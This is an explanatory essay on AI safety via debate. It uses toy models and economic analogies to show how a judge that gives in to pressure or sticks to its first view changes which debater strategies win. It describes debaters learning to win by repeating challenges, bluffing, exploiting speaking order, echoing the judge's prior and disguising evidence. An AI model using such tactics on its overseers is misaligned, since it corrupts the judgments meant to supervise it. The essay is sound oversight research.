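# How a Judge That Gives In or Digs In Changes Which Strategies Win AI Safety Debate

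## How AI safety debate works and two ways its judge can fail

AI safety debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question in front of a weaker judge, which may be a person or a smaller model, and the judge's verdict sets the reward that trains them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to get around a weakness in ordinary training from human feedback. A person can reward a good answer only by recognising it as good, and nobody may be able to do that for a very long proof or a plan with a subtle flaw. In a debate, the opposing system is as capable as the one that made the error and earns its reward by finding the flaw and explaining it, so the judge does not have to find it.

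### The game and its premise

Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Because the debate is meant to shape the systems' answers during training, a user can afterward take the opening answer without running a debate.

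One example in the 2018 paper uses a photograph of either a cat or a dog. The debaters, Alice and Bob, can see the photograph, but the judge can see only the one pixel that each debater may reveal. Alice correctly answers "cat", and Bob answers "dog". Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't concede that it is a cat's eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then needs another explanation that fits this fact too. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals that pixel to the judge.

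Bob's trouble illustrates debate's premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". His lie has to fit everything else in the picture, so Alice can refute it by finding one place where it doesn't. If the premise holds, truthful debaters should win more often, and training should push both systems towards the truth. Irving and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised judge, but they treat the premise as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

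Their own test used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games if the dishonest one had to announce its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, later found that language models arguing in writing about a reading-comprehension task also persuaded the judge more often when they had the correct answer to defend. In a debate conducted in words, either debater can try to win by insisting, but this was impossible in the digit experiment because the judge was a fixed classifier and the debaters could only choose pixels.

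### Choices of format

In the original game, Alice and Bob choose the answers they defend, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues count this free choice as a reason for optimism, because no debater has the job of fooling the judge. In most experiments, the experimenter instead assigns sides, telling one debater to defend "cat" and the other "dog", whichever is true. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) assigned sides to human debaters, who argued about short stories that the judge could not read. Assigning sides guarantees that every debate contains a false answer for the honest debater to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added an intermediate form called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would give by itself and its opponent must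 defend the other.

Whether debaters are assigned sides or choose their own answers affects how much harm a faulty judge can do. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, split the game into an answering phase and an argumentation phase. Skilled debaters can foresee how the argument over any pair of answers would end, and they pick their answers accordingly. Suppose a clever speaker can persuade the judge to accept "dog" whatever the photograph shows. If sides are assigned, Bob wins debates he ought to lose, but if the debaters can choose their answers, Alice may start answering "dog" as well.

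Debaters can also speak in sequence or at the same time. In sequence, the second speaker can answer the opponent's final statement but faces no reply to their own, so they can risk bolder claims. Moving second helped slightly even when the judge was the digit classifier. Against a liar committed to its digit, the honest debater won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Simultaneous turns, which Khan and colleagues used, remove the chance to reply last, but the judge still reads one statement after the other. Kenton and colleagues always placed Alice's argument before Bob's in the transcript, even when the two wrote at the same time, and found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates. Khan and colleagues had their model judges read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped.

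Debates also differ in when the judge commits to an answer. In most experiments with model judges, the judge gives a single verdict at the end. The human judges of Michael and colleagues stated a probability for each answer before the first speech and revised it every round, and the debaters could see these probabilities. This records an initial verdict, meaning the answer the judge holds before hearing the debate or before a given challenge. The judge then has a position to defend, and the debaters know what to attack. In these debates the judges had little to defend at the start because the stories were fiction, and in 91% of debates they opened between 45% and 55%. They formed positions later. In a third of their mistakes, they had ended the debate too early, either after one round or right after switching answers, so neither debater could respond to their latest reasoning.

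### What a sound judge does

To call a judge too yielding or too stubborn, one needs a standard for how far it ought to move. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, supplies it. A sound judge begins with some odds on "cat" against "dog". At each statement it asks how much more likely it would be to hear that statement, given everything said so far, if the animal were a cat than if it were a dog, and it multiplies the odds by that ratio. Kovařík and Carey use the logarithmic form of the rule, in which the multiplication becomes a sum:

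final log-odds = starting log-odds + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Here each e is the logarithm of one statement's ratio. With logarithms to base 2, zero means even odds, +1 means two to one for "cat", −1 means two to one for "dog", and every further unit doubles the odds.

Suppose the judge favors "dog" at two to one before it hears any arguments, perhaps because it believes that people photograph dogs more often. It considers Alice's claim about the eye eight times as likely if the animal is a cat, Bob's point about the blade of grass twice as likely if it is a dog, and Alice's reply four times as likely if it is a cat. These ratios are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any others. The last column is for a faulty judge, described below.

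| Step | Evidence for "cat" | Sound judge, running total | Judge that counts evidence against "dog" at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | – | −1 | −1 |
| Alice: a cat's green eye | +3 | +2 | −0.25 |
| Bob: a blade of grass | −1 | +1 | −1.25 |
| Alice: no green above or below | +2 | +3 | −0.75 |

The sound judge finishes at +3, or odds of eight to one for "cat", a probability of about 89%. Alice's statements moved the judge by 5 units and Bob's by 1. The difference of 4 is the truth advantage in this debate, which is how much more an honest debater's arguments move a sound judge than a dishonest debater's do. It was large enough to outweigh the judge's initial lean toward the wrong answer.

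The ratios must depend on who is speaking, since a sound judge knows that Bob will mention only what supports "dog". Alice's claim about the eye deserves 3 units largely because Bob could have used his pixel to expose it if it were false. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's formal model is simpler and treats each revealed fact as if nobody had selected it.

Order can also matter to a sound judge. If the arguments are independent of each other once the answer is fixed, they add up to the same total in any order. But Alice's remark about the missing green is worth 2 units only after Bob has said "grass".

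### Capitulation and entrenchment

Suppose Bob gets one more turn and says that it is a dog, that he has said so all along, and that the judge should think again. A sound judge gives this a ratio of one, which adds zero units, so it stays at +3. It might even move further towards "cat", because Bob seems to have run out of arguments. Another judge responds to the challenge by taking 4 units off its confidence and ends at −1, which is two to one for "dog". Capitulation means moving away from a verdict further than the arguments warrant because someone challenged it, kept challenging it, or challenged it last. Pressure is anything a debater does that moves the judge without giving it evidence, such as repetition, length or emphasis.

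Entrenchment is the opposite failure, in which the judge gives too little weight to arguments against its initial verdict. The judge in the table's last column began with "dog" and gives arguments against it a quarter of their proper weight. After the same debate, it finishes at −0.75, still favoring "dog". Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem under the name "belief bias", people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They asked whether any argument from Bob could succeed if Alice opened with a falsehood that the judge already believed.

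An entrenched judge underweights each new piece of evidence, and if it gives the evidence no weight at all, no debate will help, however long. Starting with the wrong answer is not enough to make a judge entrenched. The sound judge in the table also began with "dog", but a mistaken prior is a fixed handicap that enough good evidence will overcome.

A judge can also change sides often without capitulating. Kovařík and Carey construct questions on which even a judge that updates correctly swings with every statement. For example, the question might be whether the number of "on" switches in a row is odd, when the judge believes that almost all of them are off. When Alice reveals one that is on, the judge becomes confident that the number is odd. When Bob reveals another, it becomes just as confident that the number is even. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after successive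 statements, and treat swings that continue to the end as a sign that debate is not working. This check is useful, but it can't distinguish a judge that gives in to pressure from a question that makes even a correct judge swing. Telling them apart requires keeping the evidence the same and varying only the pressure.

Capitulation, as defined here, depends on what the arguments warranted, not on whether the new verdict is correct. If Alice had worn the judge down by repeating "cat" ten times, the judge would have capitulated even though its new verdict was right. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a stress test of model judges by researchers at Meta, instead counts a change of verdict towards the known right answer as corrective and a change away from it as corrupting.

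The same judge can fail in both ways. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident language models should be after receiving advice of stated accuracy. The models kept their initial answer too often when they could see it, and they gave opposing advice too much weight.

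### Giving in to whom?

A chatbot that gives in to a single user can only move toward that user's view. A debate judge hears from two sides, and every attack on "cat" is also a defence of "dog", so who gains when the judge gives in depends on what it responds to. It may yield to the last speaker, to the debater who renews the challenge most often, or to the one who writes most. The extra weight a judge gives to whoever speaks last is called a last-word bonus.

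A judge's habits of rewarding length, repetition and the last word can favour different debaters in the same debate. Alice might write longer statements, Bob might repeat himself more, and the rules might give either of them the final turn. These habits also need different remedies. Khan and colleagues limited each debater's argument to 150 words, which removes most of the advantage of length but doesn't stop a debater from using all 150 words to repeat an earlier point. Choosing the final speaker at random shares the last-word advantage fairly over many debates, but in any single debate one debater still gets it, and that may be the debater who is wrong.

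### The true answer and truthful conduct

"Honesty wins" in debate can mean that the debater with the true answer gets the verdict, or that a debater does best by behaving truthfully, which includes not bluffing and admitting mistakes. Kovařík and Carey formally measure success by the answer alone, as the distance between the winning answer and the truth. Irving and colleagues hope more broadly that, when neither debater could gain by changing strategy, both will be trying to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

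The true answer can do better through untruthful conduct, even before a sound judge. Suppose Alice notices halfway through that the rectangle she said showed an eye lies on a green collar. The animal is still a cat. If she withdraws the claim, the judge properly takes back the units it gave her and returns to leaning towards "dog". If she bluffs and Bob misses it, "cat" wins. The original proposal also penalizes retractions. In its example about where to go on holiday, a debater suggests Alaska, meets a good counterargument and says "Wait, no...Hawaii!" The debater should lose for this, because fully trained debaters will have put forward their best case from the start. Debaters still in training will not have, so the rule penalizes them for correcting errors. Irving and colleagues mention a variant that would ease this by using a separate agent for each step of the debate, so that no agent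 has a reason to defend an earlier one's misstatement.

An exposed bluff is also hard to interpret. If Alice invents a detail and Bob exposes it, a sound judge considers only what this implies about the animal. If debaters with true answers bluff as often as debaters with false ones, the judge discards that detail but learns nothing else, and Alice may still win. Experiments that assign sides cannot settle whether being truthful helps a debater win, because they require one debater to defend a false answer, however accurate the details it gives.

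In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker addresses the worry that rewarding debaters for winning rewards them for lying. He relies on the opposing debater to point out the lie, and on the judge to accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith. Irving and colleagues likewise want the judge to punish misleading statements once the opponent has exposed them, even if the original question then goes unanswered. Both proposals go beyond Bayesian updating, because the judge must sometimes rule against a debater whose answer it still believes.

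## What each judge failure rewards: a worked model

Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts learn the strategies that win those verdicts. A small model shows which strategies win when the judge gives in and which win when it digs in. The model is an original illustration, not a published result. Its numbers are arbitrary, but they make the thresholds easy to find.

### Three judges, one debate

Alice defends the true answer, "cat", and Bob defends "dog". The judge's opinion is a single number, its log-odds for "cat", and the judge rules for "cat" if that number ends above zero. The model uses natural logarithms instead of the earlier example's base-2 logarithms, so adding one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 instead of 2.

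Before the debate, the judge stands at +b if its initial verdict is right, which happens with probability a, and at −b if it is wrong. The truth advantage is e. What happens next depends on the judge:

- A sound judge adds e to its starting point, so it ends at b + e or at −b + e.
- An entrenched judge counts evidence against its initial verdict at only (1 − k) of its worth. It ends at b + e if it began right and at −b + (1 − k)e if it began wrong.
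- A capitulating judge drops its starting point when the debaters challenge it. It ends at e + c × (Alice's challenges − Bob's challenges), plus r if Alice speaks last or minus r if she speaks first.

A challenge here is a statement of pure pressure. Each one moves the capitulating judge by c, and r is its last-word bonus.

In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) model an audience's choice as depending on the truth, the audience's biases and the resources that the rival parties spend. Our model adds up evidence as Kovařík and Carey do. They leave biased judges to future work and suggest starting with a judge whose prior is wrong, whereas the faults in our model lie in how the judge handles its prior and the arguments once the debate begins. The capitulating judge most closely resembles the people modeled in *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019), who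 give their earlier beliefs too little weight. They multiply their prior log-odds by a number α between 0 and 1 before adding the new evidence. A sound judge has α = 1, and the capitulating judge is the extreme case, α = 0.

Now let a = 0.7, b = 0.8 and e = 1. A starting point of 0.8 means 69% confidence, which is about right for a judge whose initial verdict is correct 70% of the time.

| Judge | Ends at, if it began right | Ends at, if it began wrong | "Cat" wins |
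|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.8 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Entrenched, k = 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 70% |
| Capitulating, r = 0.5, equal challenges | 1.5 or 0.5 | 1.5 or 0.5 | 100% |
| Capitulating, r = 1.5, equal challenges | 2.5 or −0.5 | 2.5 or −0.5 | 50% |
| Capitulating, c = 0.4, r = 0, Bob makes three more challenges | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0% |

Where a cell has two numbers, the higher one applies when Alice speaks last, and a coin toss decides the order.

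Without a debate, the judge would be right 70% of the time. The debate raises a sound judge's accuracy to 100% but leaves an entrenched judge's at 70%. An entrenched judge keeps a wrong initial view whenever k exceeds 1 − b/e, which is 0.2 with these numbers, so even a judge that discounts opposing evidence by just over a fifth gets no benefit from the debate.

With the capitulating judge, "cat" always wins if the last-word bonus r is smaller than the truth advantage e and both sides press equally hard. When the initial verdict was wrong, this judge even ends up favoring "cat" more strongly than the sound judge does, because the opinion it dropped was a mistake. If r is larger than e, the last speaker always wins, so the truth does no better than chance.

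Bob can also win by making more than e/c extra challenges, which is 2.5 here. Two leave the judge at +0.2, and a third takes it to −0.2. The two weaknesses add up. With r = 0.5 and c = 0.4, Bob needs two extra challenges to win if he speaks last, but four if Alice does.

### When the true answer is harder to argue

All of this assumes that the true answer has clearly better arguments. Changing e changes which judge does best. In the table below, the capitulating judge hears equal challenges and has no last-word bonus.

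| Truth advantage e | Sound | Entrenched, k = 0.5 | Capitulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

At e = 0.5, the capitulating judge beats the sound one because the evidence is too weak for the sound judge to overturn a wrong initial verdict, while the capitulating judge has already abandoned its own. If e is negative, capitulating badly hurts accuracy, because the judge gives up a verdict that was usually right and follows arguments that favor the wrong answer.

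A negative e is possible even when both debaters argue as well as they can. Kovařík and Carey call questions where this happens unfair. Suppose the question is whether twenty switches in a row are all on, and they are. Alice has to reveal all twenty to prove it, while Bob only has to avoid revealing any. If the debate ends before Alice finishes, the false answer wins. An entrenched judge that already believed the switches were on would not be misled, and at e = −1 it does better than the sound judge. Sound updating brings a judge closer to the truth on average, but it can still mislead on a particular question.

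Neither failure is worse in general. Entrenchment does the most harm when judges are often wrong and the true answer is easy to argue for, while capitulation does the most harm when judges are usually right and a short debate favours the false answer.

### Best replies to a judge that gives in

So far the debaters have not acted strategically. But they are trained to win, so each will look for a best reply, the strategy that does best against what the other is doing.

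In this version of the model, a challenge carries no penalty. One more challenge can turn a loss into a win but never the opposite, so both debaters make as many as the rules allow. If the limit is five each, the challenges cancel and the judge ends at e + r or e − r, the same as with no challenges. The true answer can still win, but only if Alice makes challenges too. With c = 0.4 and r = 0, she needs at least three against Bob's five. She loses if she states her evidence once and stops, which is how one might want an honest debater to behave.

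Training with such a judge therefore teaches both debaters to challenge it repeatedly, even the one defending the truth. A low limit on challenges would remove the need for this. If each debater may make only two, Alice wins without making any.

Real debates also limit how much each side can say, so a challenge leaves less room for arguments. Suppose each debater makes four statements. Alice has four arguments, worth 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a sound judge. Bob's are worth 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If they make all eight arguments, the totals are 2 and 1, for the same truth advantage of 1 as before. But each debater will replace any argument worth less than c with a challenge.

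| Worth of a challenge, c | Alice's four statements | Bob's four statements | Judge ends at, with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 arguments (2.0) | 4 arguments (1.0) | +1.0 |
| 0.4 | 2 arguments, 2 challenges (2.4) | 1 argument, 3 challenges (1.7) | +0.7 |
| 0.7 | 1 argument, 3 challenges (3.1) | 4 challenges (2.8) | +0.3 |
| 1.2 | 4 challenges (4.8) | 4 challenges (4.8) | 0 |

The pressure no longer cancels out, because Bob has more weak arguments to replace and so gains more from it than Alice does. The truth advantage eventually shrinks to zero. At c = 0.7 the judge hears only one piece of evidence in the whole debate. Alice still wins if the order of speaking doesn't matter, but with a last-word bonus of 0.5 she loses whenever she speaks first. The same bonus didn't make her lose when every statement carried evidence.

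Bob can also use up Alice's room instead of his own. Kovařík and Carey describe questions on which a dishonest debater raises a problem that looks serious but has an answer, which the honest debater must spend one or more turns giving. Suppose Bob replaces one of his challenges with such a distraction in the row with c = 0.4. If Alice can answer it in one statement, he gains nothing. If she needs two, her margin drops from 0.7 to 0.3, and if she needs three, she loses by 0.3.

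If the debaters can choose their answers, their best choice depends on whether r is larger than e. Suppose they press equally and challenges leave e intact. When r is smaller than e, "cat" beats "dog" in either speaking order, so both choose "cat". When r is larger, the last speaker wins with either answer. In that case, if the coin toss comes after they have chosen, each wins half the time whatever they say, so the reward gives them no reason to prefer the truth.

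If the debaters know the speaking order in advance, the reward leads them to answer at random. Assume that two debaters who give the same answer each have an even chance of the reward. The first speaker loses any disagreement, so it wants to give the same answer as the last speaker, who wants to give a different one. Each does worse if the other can predict its answer, so both toss a coin, and the winning answer is true half the time. Kovařík and Carey found something similar in their own game. When they fixed the speaking order, the second debater's best strategy was to flip a coin between the two extreme answers it could defend.

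### Best replies to a judge that digs in

Pressure achieves nothing against the entrenched judge in this model. What matters is which answer it held at the start.

Suppose the judge began with "dog", k = 0.5, and both debaters know this and can choose their answers. If Alice says "cat" and Bob says "dog", the judge ends at −0.3 and Alice loses. If she also says "dog", she has an even chance. If Bob says "cat", she can beat him by saying "dog". So "dog" is the better answer for each debater, whatever the other does. Both therefore defend the judge's initial verdict, and honesty is the better strategy only on questions where that verdict was right.

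In that case the two sides agree, so no debate takes place. The judge may see agreement between two highly capable systems as strong confirmation, even though both are only repeating the judge's own opinion. After training, a user who takes the opening answer also gets the judge's opinion, which is still wrong 30% of the time.

Hiding the judge's initial verdict from the debaters helps in some cases. If they know only that judges start out right 70% of the time, "cat" is the better bet, and telling the truth is again the best reply. But debaters that have seen thousands of verdicts may learn which kinds of question judges usually get wrong. On those questions, a is below one half and the false answer is the better bet. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges showed the debaters their probabilities every round, so the debaters did not have to guess which answer the judge favored.

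With assigned sides, Alice has to defend "cat" whatever the judge thinks. She overturns a wrong initial verdict only if

(1 − k)e > b

With b = 0.8 and k = 0.5, Alice needs a truth advantage above 1.6. If k is 0.9, she needs more than 8. Below the threshold, "cat" still wins only 70% of debates, just as with a free choice of answer, but the judge at least hears the case against its verdict. Alice can't improve her reward by switching sides, so she has to find stronger evidence or get around the discount, which applies only to arguments that the judge recognises as opposed to its view. She therefore has an incentive to defend an honest answer by slightly devious means, presenting evidence for "cat" as a neutral detail, or even as a point in favour of "dog", and revealing where it leads only after the judge has accepted it.

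### Whether longer debates help

A longer debate gives Alice room for more good arguments, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that this helps when the judge adds up evidence without discounting it. In the paper's model, each statement adds 1 to the score of the answer it supports, or 1 + λ if that answer is true, and the judge's initial beliefs give each answer a head start. An AI system advising the judge alone tries to get the judge to adopt its answer. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the judge initially gives the false answer a 90% chance, which is a head start of 2.2. One statement for the truth adds only 1.25, so the adviser does better by backing the answer the judge already prefers. But if two debaters each choose which of the two answers to back, and the debate lasts more than 2.2/0.25 rounds (at least nine), both choose the truth, even if each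 would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

With entrenchment, Alice's statements add only (1 − k) × 1.25 each because they contradict the judge's initial verdict, while Bob's still add 1. If k is 0.1, she gains 0.125 on him each round and needs eighteen rounds to catch up instead of nine. If k is 0.2, she gains nothing, so she never catches up. If k is above 0.2, Bob's lead grows every round, so a longer debate makes the judge more confident in the wrong answer. In general, Alice can catch up only if k is below λ/(1 + λ), which is small when the truth is only slightly easier to argue for.

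This is harsher than the formula (1 − k)e, which discounts only the amount by which Alice's evidence exceeds Bob's. A judge that discounts every opposing argument separately, as the definition of entrenchment implies, also loses some of Alice's evidence that should have cancelled Bob's. The result fits with earlier work on confirmation bias. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models people who misread new information as support for what they already believe, and shows that they can become nearly certain of something false no matter how much they learn.

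### Verdicts formed during the debate

Many judges begin with no opinion and form one as they listen. The speaking order then determines which debater benefits from the judge's tendency to give in or dig in.

The judge starts at zero and hears one statement from each debater. Alice's is worth 2 and Bob's is worth 1, so the truth advantage is again 1. The entrenched judge treats its belief after the first statement as its verdict and discounts the second statement by k = 0.6. The capitulating judge keeps only 40% of the first speaker's lead when the second speaker challenges it (α = 0.4 in Benjamin and colleagues' terms).

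| Order | Sound | Entrenched | Capitulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice first, Bob last | +1.0 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Bob first, Alice last | +1.0 | −0.2 | +1.6 |

The entrenched judge favours the first speaker and the capitulating judge favours the last. In both cases, Bob's position in the speaking order makes up for having half as much evidence.

The advantage grows in longer debates before a capitulating judge. Benjamin and colleagues assume that the belief a person reaches after one piece of evidence becomes their prior for the next, and that they underweight this prior too. A statement's influence then falls exponentially with the number of statements that follow it. With α = 0.4, a point with three statements after it keeps about 6% of its original weight. Debaters before such a judge should save their best point for their last turn, because most of what they prove early will have little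 effect on the verdict.

Debaters facing an entrenched judge should open with their best point, and a liar should open with its boldest lie. Suppose Bob opens with a false claim that moves the judge 1 point towards "dog", and Alice refutes it completely. A sound judge would return to zero, but the entrenched judge subtracts only 0.4 and still leans towards "dog" by 0.6. Alice would need two and a half equally strong refutations to undo one false statement, which reverses the premise of Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

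When the arguments are independent, their order makes no difference to a sound judge, so the direction of an order effect could help diagnose a faulty judge. Kovařík and Carey suggest that, in general, a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if reversing the order changes the rewards a lot. They mention that real debates might favour the first speaker through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first impression. A first-speaker advantage would then suggest entrenchment, and a last-speaker advantage capitulation.

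But a judge with no order effect can still be unsound. Suppose a judge has both faults, keeping 40% of its lead when challenged and counting the challenger's argument at 40% of its worth. It ends at +0.4 in either order, so a test that only swaps the speakers would miss both faults. This combination is a realistic worry, given the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested.

Khan and colleagues had fresh copies of the judge read the debate in both orders. Averaging the judge's confidence across the two orders fixes the problem in the table, because either faulty judge then averages +0.7 and "cat" wins. Counting verdicts instead produces a tie, with one for each side. Neither method helps if the judge was entrenched in a wrong answer before the debate, because every copy starts with the same mistake.

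### What the model leaves out

The model gives each challenge the same fixed strength, whoever makes it. *Jagged Judges* includes a test in which a second language model reads the judge's instructions and the whole conversation, then writes each new message to attack the reasons the judge has just given. A debater that is better at this moves the judge further with each challenge, so equal limits on pressure protect the truth only when both debaters are about equally good at applying it. If Bob's challenges are worth 0.6 and Alice's 0.4, five from each leave the judge at zero, and a sixth from each gives Bob the verdict.

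The worked model also treats capitulation and entrenchment as fixed traits. When Kumaran and colleagues hid a language model's initial answer from it and gave it opposing advice, it almost always switched if its initial confidence was below a certain level, and abruptly stopped switching above it. A debater facing such a judge would want to know how confident the judge is before deciding whether to press or agree.

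The model also doesn't let a debater stay silent. In one of the cases Benjamin and colleagues analyse, a persuader whose audience already agrees may withhold even favourable evidence, because any new information would make the audience neglect its existing beliefs. A debater the judge already favours has the same reason to stay silent, although its opponent will normally speak anyway.

Adding more debaters can reverse the outcome. In Sornwanee's model, three debaters who each slightly prefer the judge to be wrong all choose the false answer. Two speakers produce more total evidence than one, and a small advantage for the truth can't make up the difference. The judge adds up whatever arguments it hears without accounting for why they reached it, so this happens even though it has no special weakness for repetition.

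A more sophisticated judge may still learn nothing from a debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that a judge gains nothing from a zero-sum debate if the debaters care only about persuading and can send any message without penalty. At equilibrium their messages carry no information, so the judge does just as well by ignoring them. This judge would look completely entrenched, with k = 1, even though it is responding correctly to worthless arguments. Setting e at 1 assumes that something makes true claims more convincing than false ones, such as the pixel that Alice can reveal when Bob lies about its colour.

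## Economic models of evaluators who yield to pressure or favour agreement

Economists have modelled similar incentives among people whose pay depends on someone else's judgement, such as a manager deciding who gets a promotion, a supervisor rating a worker's report, or a reader deciding which newspaper to trust. In several of these models the evaluator reasons correctly, so some of the bad incentives in the worked model can arise even when the judge has neither fault.

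### Lobbying a manager who can be persuaded

Milgrom (1987), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, studied firms whose managers have discretion over decisions that affect their employees. Employees spend valuable time trying to influence the manager, which economists call influence activities. They can do this honestly, for example by preparing a much fuller case than the decision warrants. Even a strong-willed manager has reason to listen, because her employees know things she doesn't, and they lobby because what she hears might change her mind.

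Refusing to listen to lobbying would save the effort spent on it but lose the information it carries. To see how much effort is at stake, suppose two employees want the same job, which is worth V to each. Assume, as economists often do when modelling contests, that each one's chance of getting it equals their share of the total lobbying. If one spends x and the other spends y, a little more effort by the first raises their chance at a rate of y/(x + y)². The first stops when that rate times V equals 1, because beyond that point extra effort exceeds the expected gain. The second faces the same choice, so each spends V/4. Together they spend V/2, and each gets the job half the time, just as if neither had lobbied.

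If hearing from the employees improves the decision by an amount worth G to the firm, the manager should listen only if G exceeds the cost of the lobbying, V/2. For a job worth $40,000 to each employee, that cost is $20,000. A better appointment may well be worth more than that, but a better allocation of two similar offices is not. This fits Milgrom's conclusion that an efficient firm limits its managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees and little to the firm. Such a firm might give the nicer office to whoever has worked there longest.

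A fixed rule works better than a manager's intention to ignore lobbying. Once employees have spent the effort to prepare their cases, she may as well read them, and employees prepare them because they can foresee this. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, extend the argument to any central authority, public or private. An authority that can intervene will attract lobbying and intervene too often, and these costs have to be weighed against the benefits of centralization. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) looks for communication rules that limit the waste while keeping decisions accurate. Its setting is close to debate, since one or more informed parties try to sway a decision-maker who must choose between two actions.

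Debaters before a capitulating judge resemble the two employees because both sides apply pressure and much of it cancels out. A word limit is a milder version of the manager's refusal to listen. Lobbying does harm by taking employees away from their jobs. Debaters have no other job, so the harm is that the judge loses the arguments they would have made instead. A manager who stops listening can still make a tolerable decision, but debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone.

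Milgrom's remedy is also hard to apply to training. In many training debates nobody needs the answer, but the debaters' whole reward depends on the judge's decision, so G is small and V is large. In a firm, that would be a reason to take the decision away from the manager, but taking it away from a debate judge would remove the reward that trains the debaters.

### Workers who tell the boss what the boss thinks

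Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied workers whose firms rely on a supervisor's subjective evaluation. The firm wants the worker to investigate a question carefully, but it has no objective measure of whether he did. Paying him when his answer agrees with his supervisor's opinion gives him a reason to work, but also a reason to say what he expects her to think. Prendergast's main result is that this desire to conform follows from the firm's need to motivate effort, so it can arise even if the supervisor isn't vain or stubborn.

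In an invented example, a worker must say whether a new product will sell, and both answers are equally likely at the start. His supervisor has a private opinion that is right 70% of the time. The worker is right 90% of the time if he investigates and 75% of the time if he only glances at the data. Their errors are independent. He gets a $1,000 bonus if his answer matches her opinion.

If he has no idea what she thinks, his careful finding matches her opinion 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A quick glance would match it 60% of the time, so investigating earns him an extra $60 on average. Reporting what he finds is also his best choice, so the bonus works as the firm intended.

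Now suppose he overhears a remark that reveals the supervisor's opinion with 75% accuracy. Repeating the remark wins the bonus 75% of the time. If the remark contradicts his careful finding, the finding has only a 39% chance of matching her opinion, so he should drop it. Since he will repeat the remark whatever he finds, he has no reason to investigate.

| Arrangement | What the worker reports | How often it is right |
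|---|---|---|
| Bonus for agreement, supervisor's opinion hidden | His careful finding | 90% |
| Bonus for agreement, remark overheard | The remark | 60% |
| Flat wage | His quick impression | 75% |

The worker who hears the remark gives advice that is worse than the supervisor's own opinion and tells her nothing new. If he is paid a flat wage, he has no reason to investigate, but he also has no reason to conform, and the firm gets a better answer. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. He also finds that the incentive to conform is likely to lead to more centralized decisions.

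Making the worker more knowledgeable doesn't solve the problem. In the example, even a worker who always knew the right answer would match the supervisor 70% of the time by reporting it and 75% of the time by repeating the remark. Debaters are supposed to know more than their judge, but that alone won't stop them from telling the judge what it already thinks.

The analogy weakens when the judge can change its mind. Prendergast's problem is most severe when the worker has to match an opinion that his report can't change. A debater has to match the verdict given after both sides have argued, so it can defend an unpopular answer and try to persuade the judge. The more entrenched the judge is, the closer the final verdict is to its initial view, and the more the debater's position resembles the worker's.

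### Newspapers that slant towards their readers

Readers can also reward agreement even when all they want is accuracy. *Media Bias And Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models readers who are unsure which news outlets are reliable. They judge an outlet partly by whether its reports seem plausible, so an outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to slant its reports towards what readers already believe.

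Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a bridge is safe. Half of all news outlets are reliable, meaning they are always right, and the other half choose their report by coin toss. The reader therefore expects a reliable outlet to report "safe" with 80% probability and an unreliable one with 50% probability. After reading "safe", the reader's confidence that the outlet is reliable should rise from 50% to 62%. After reading "unsafe", it should fall from 50% to 29%. Even though the reader reasons correctly, a reliable outlet that knows the bridge is unsafe loses trust by reporting it.

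This changes if the reader later learns the truth. A correct report then raises the reader's confidence to 67%, and a false one lowers it to zero. With these numbers, the outlet does better by reporting "unsafe" if the chance that the reader will find out is more than about a third. The calculation assumes that the reader takes every report as the outlet's honest finding. A reader who suspected slant would learn less from a report of "safe".

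Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when readers receive independent evidence, and more when a story's outcome takes a long time to emerge. Competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce slant. Without these checks, slant can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

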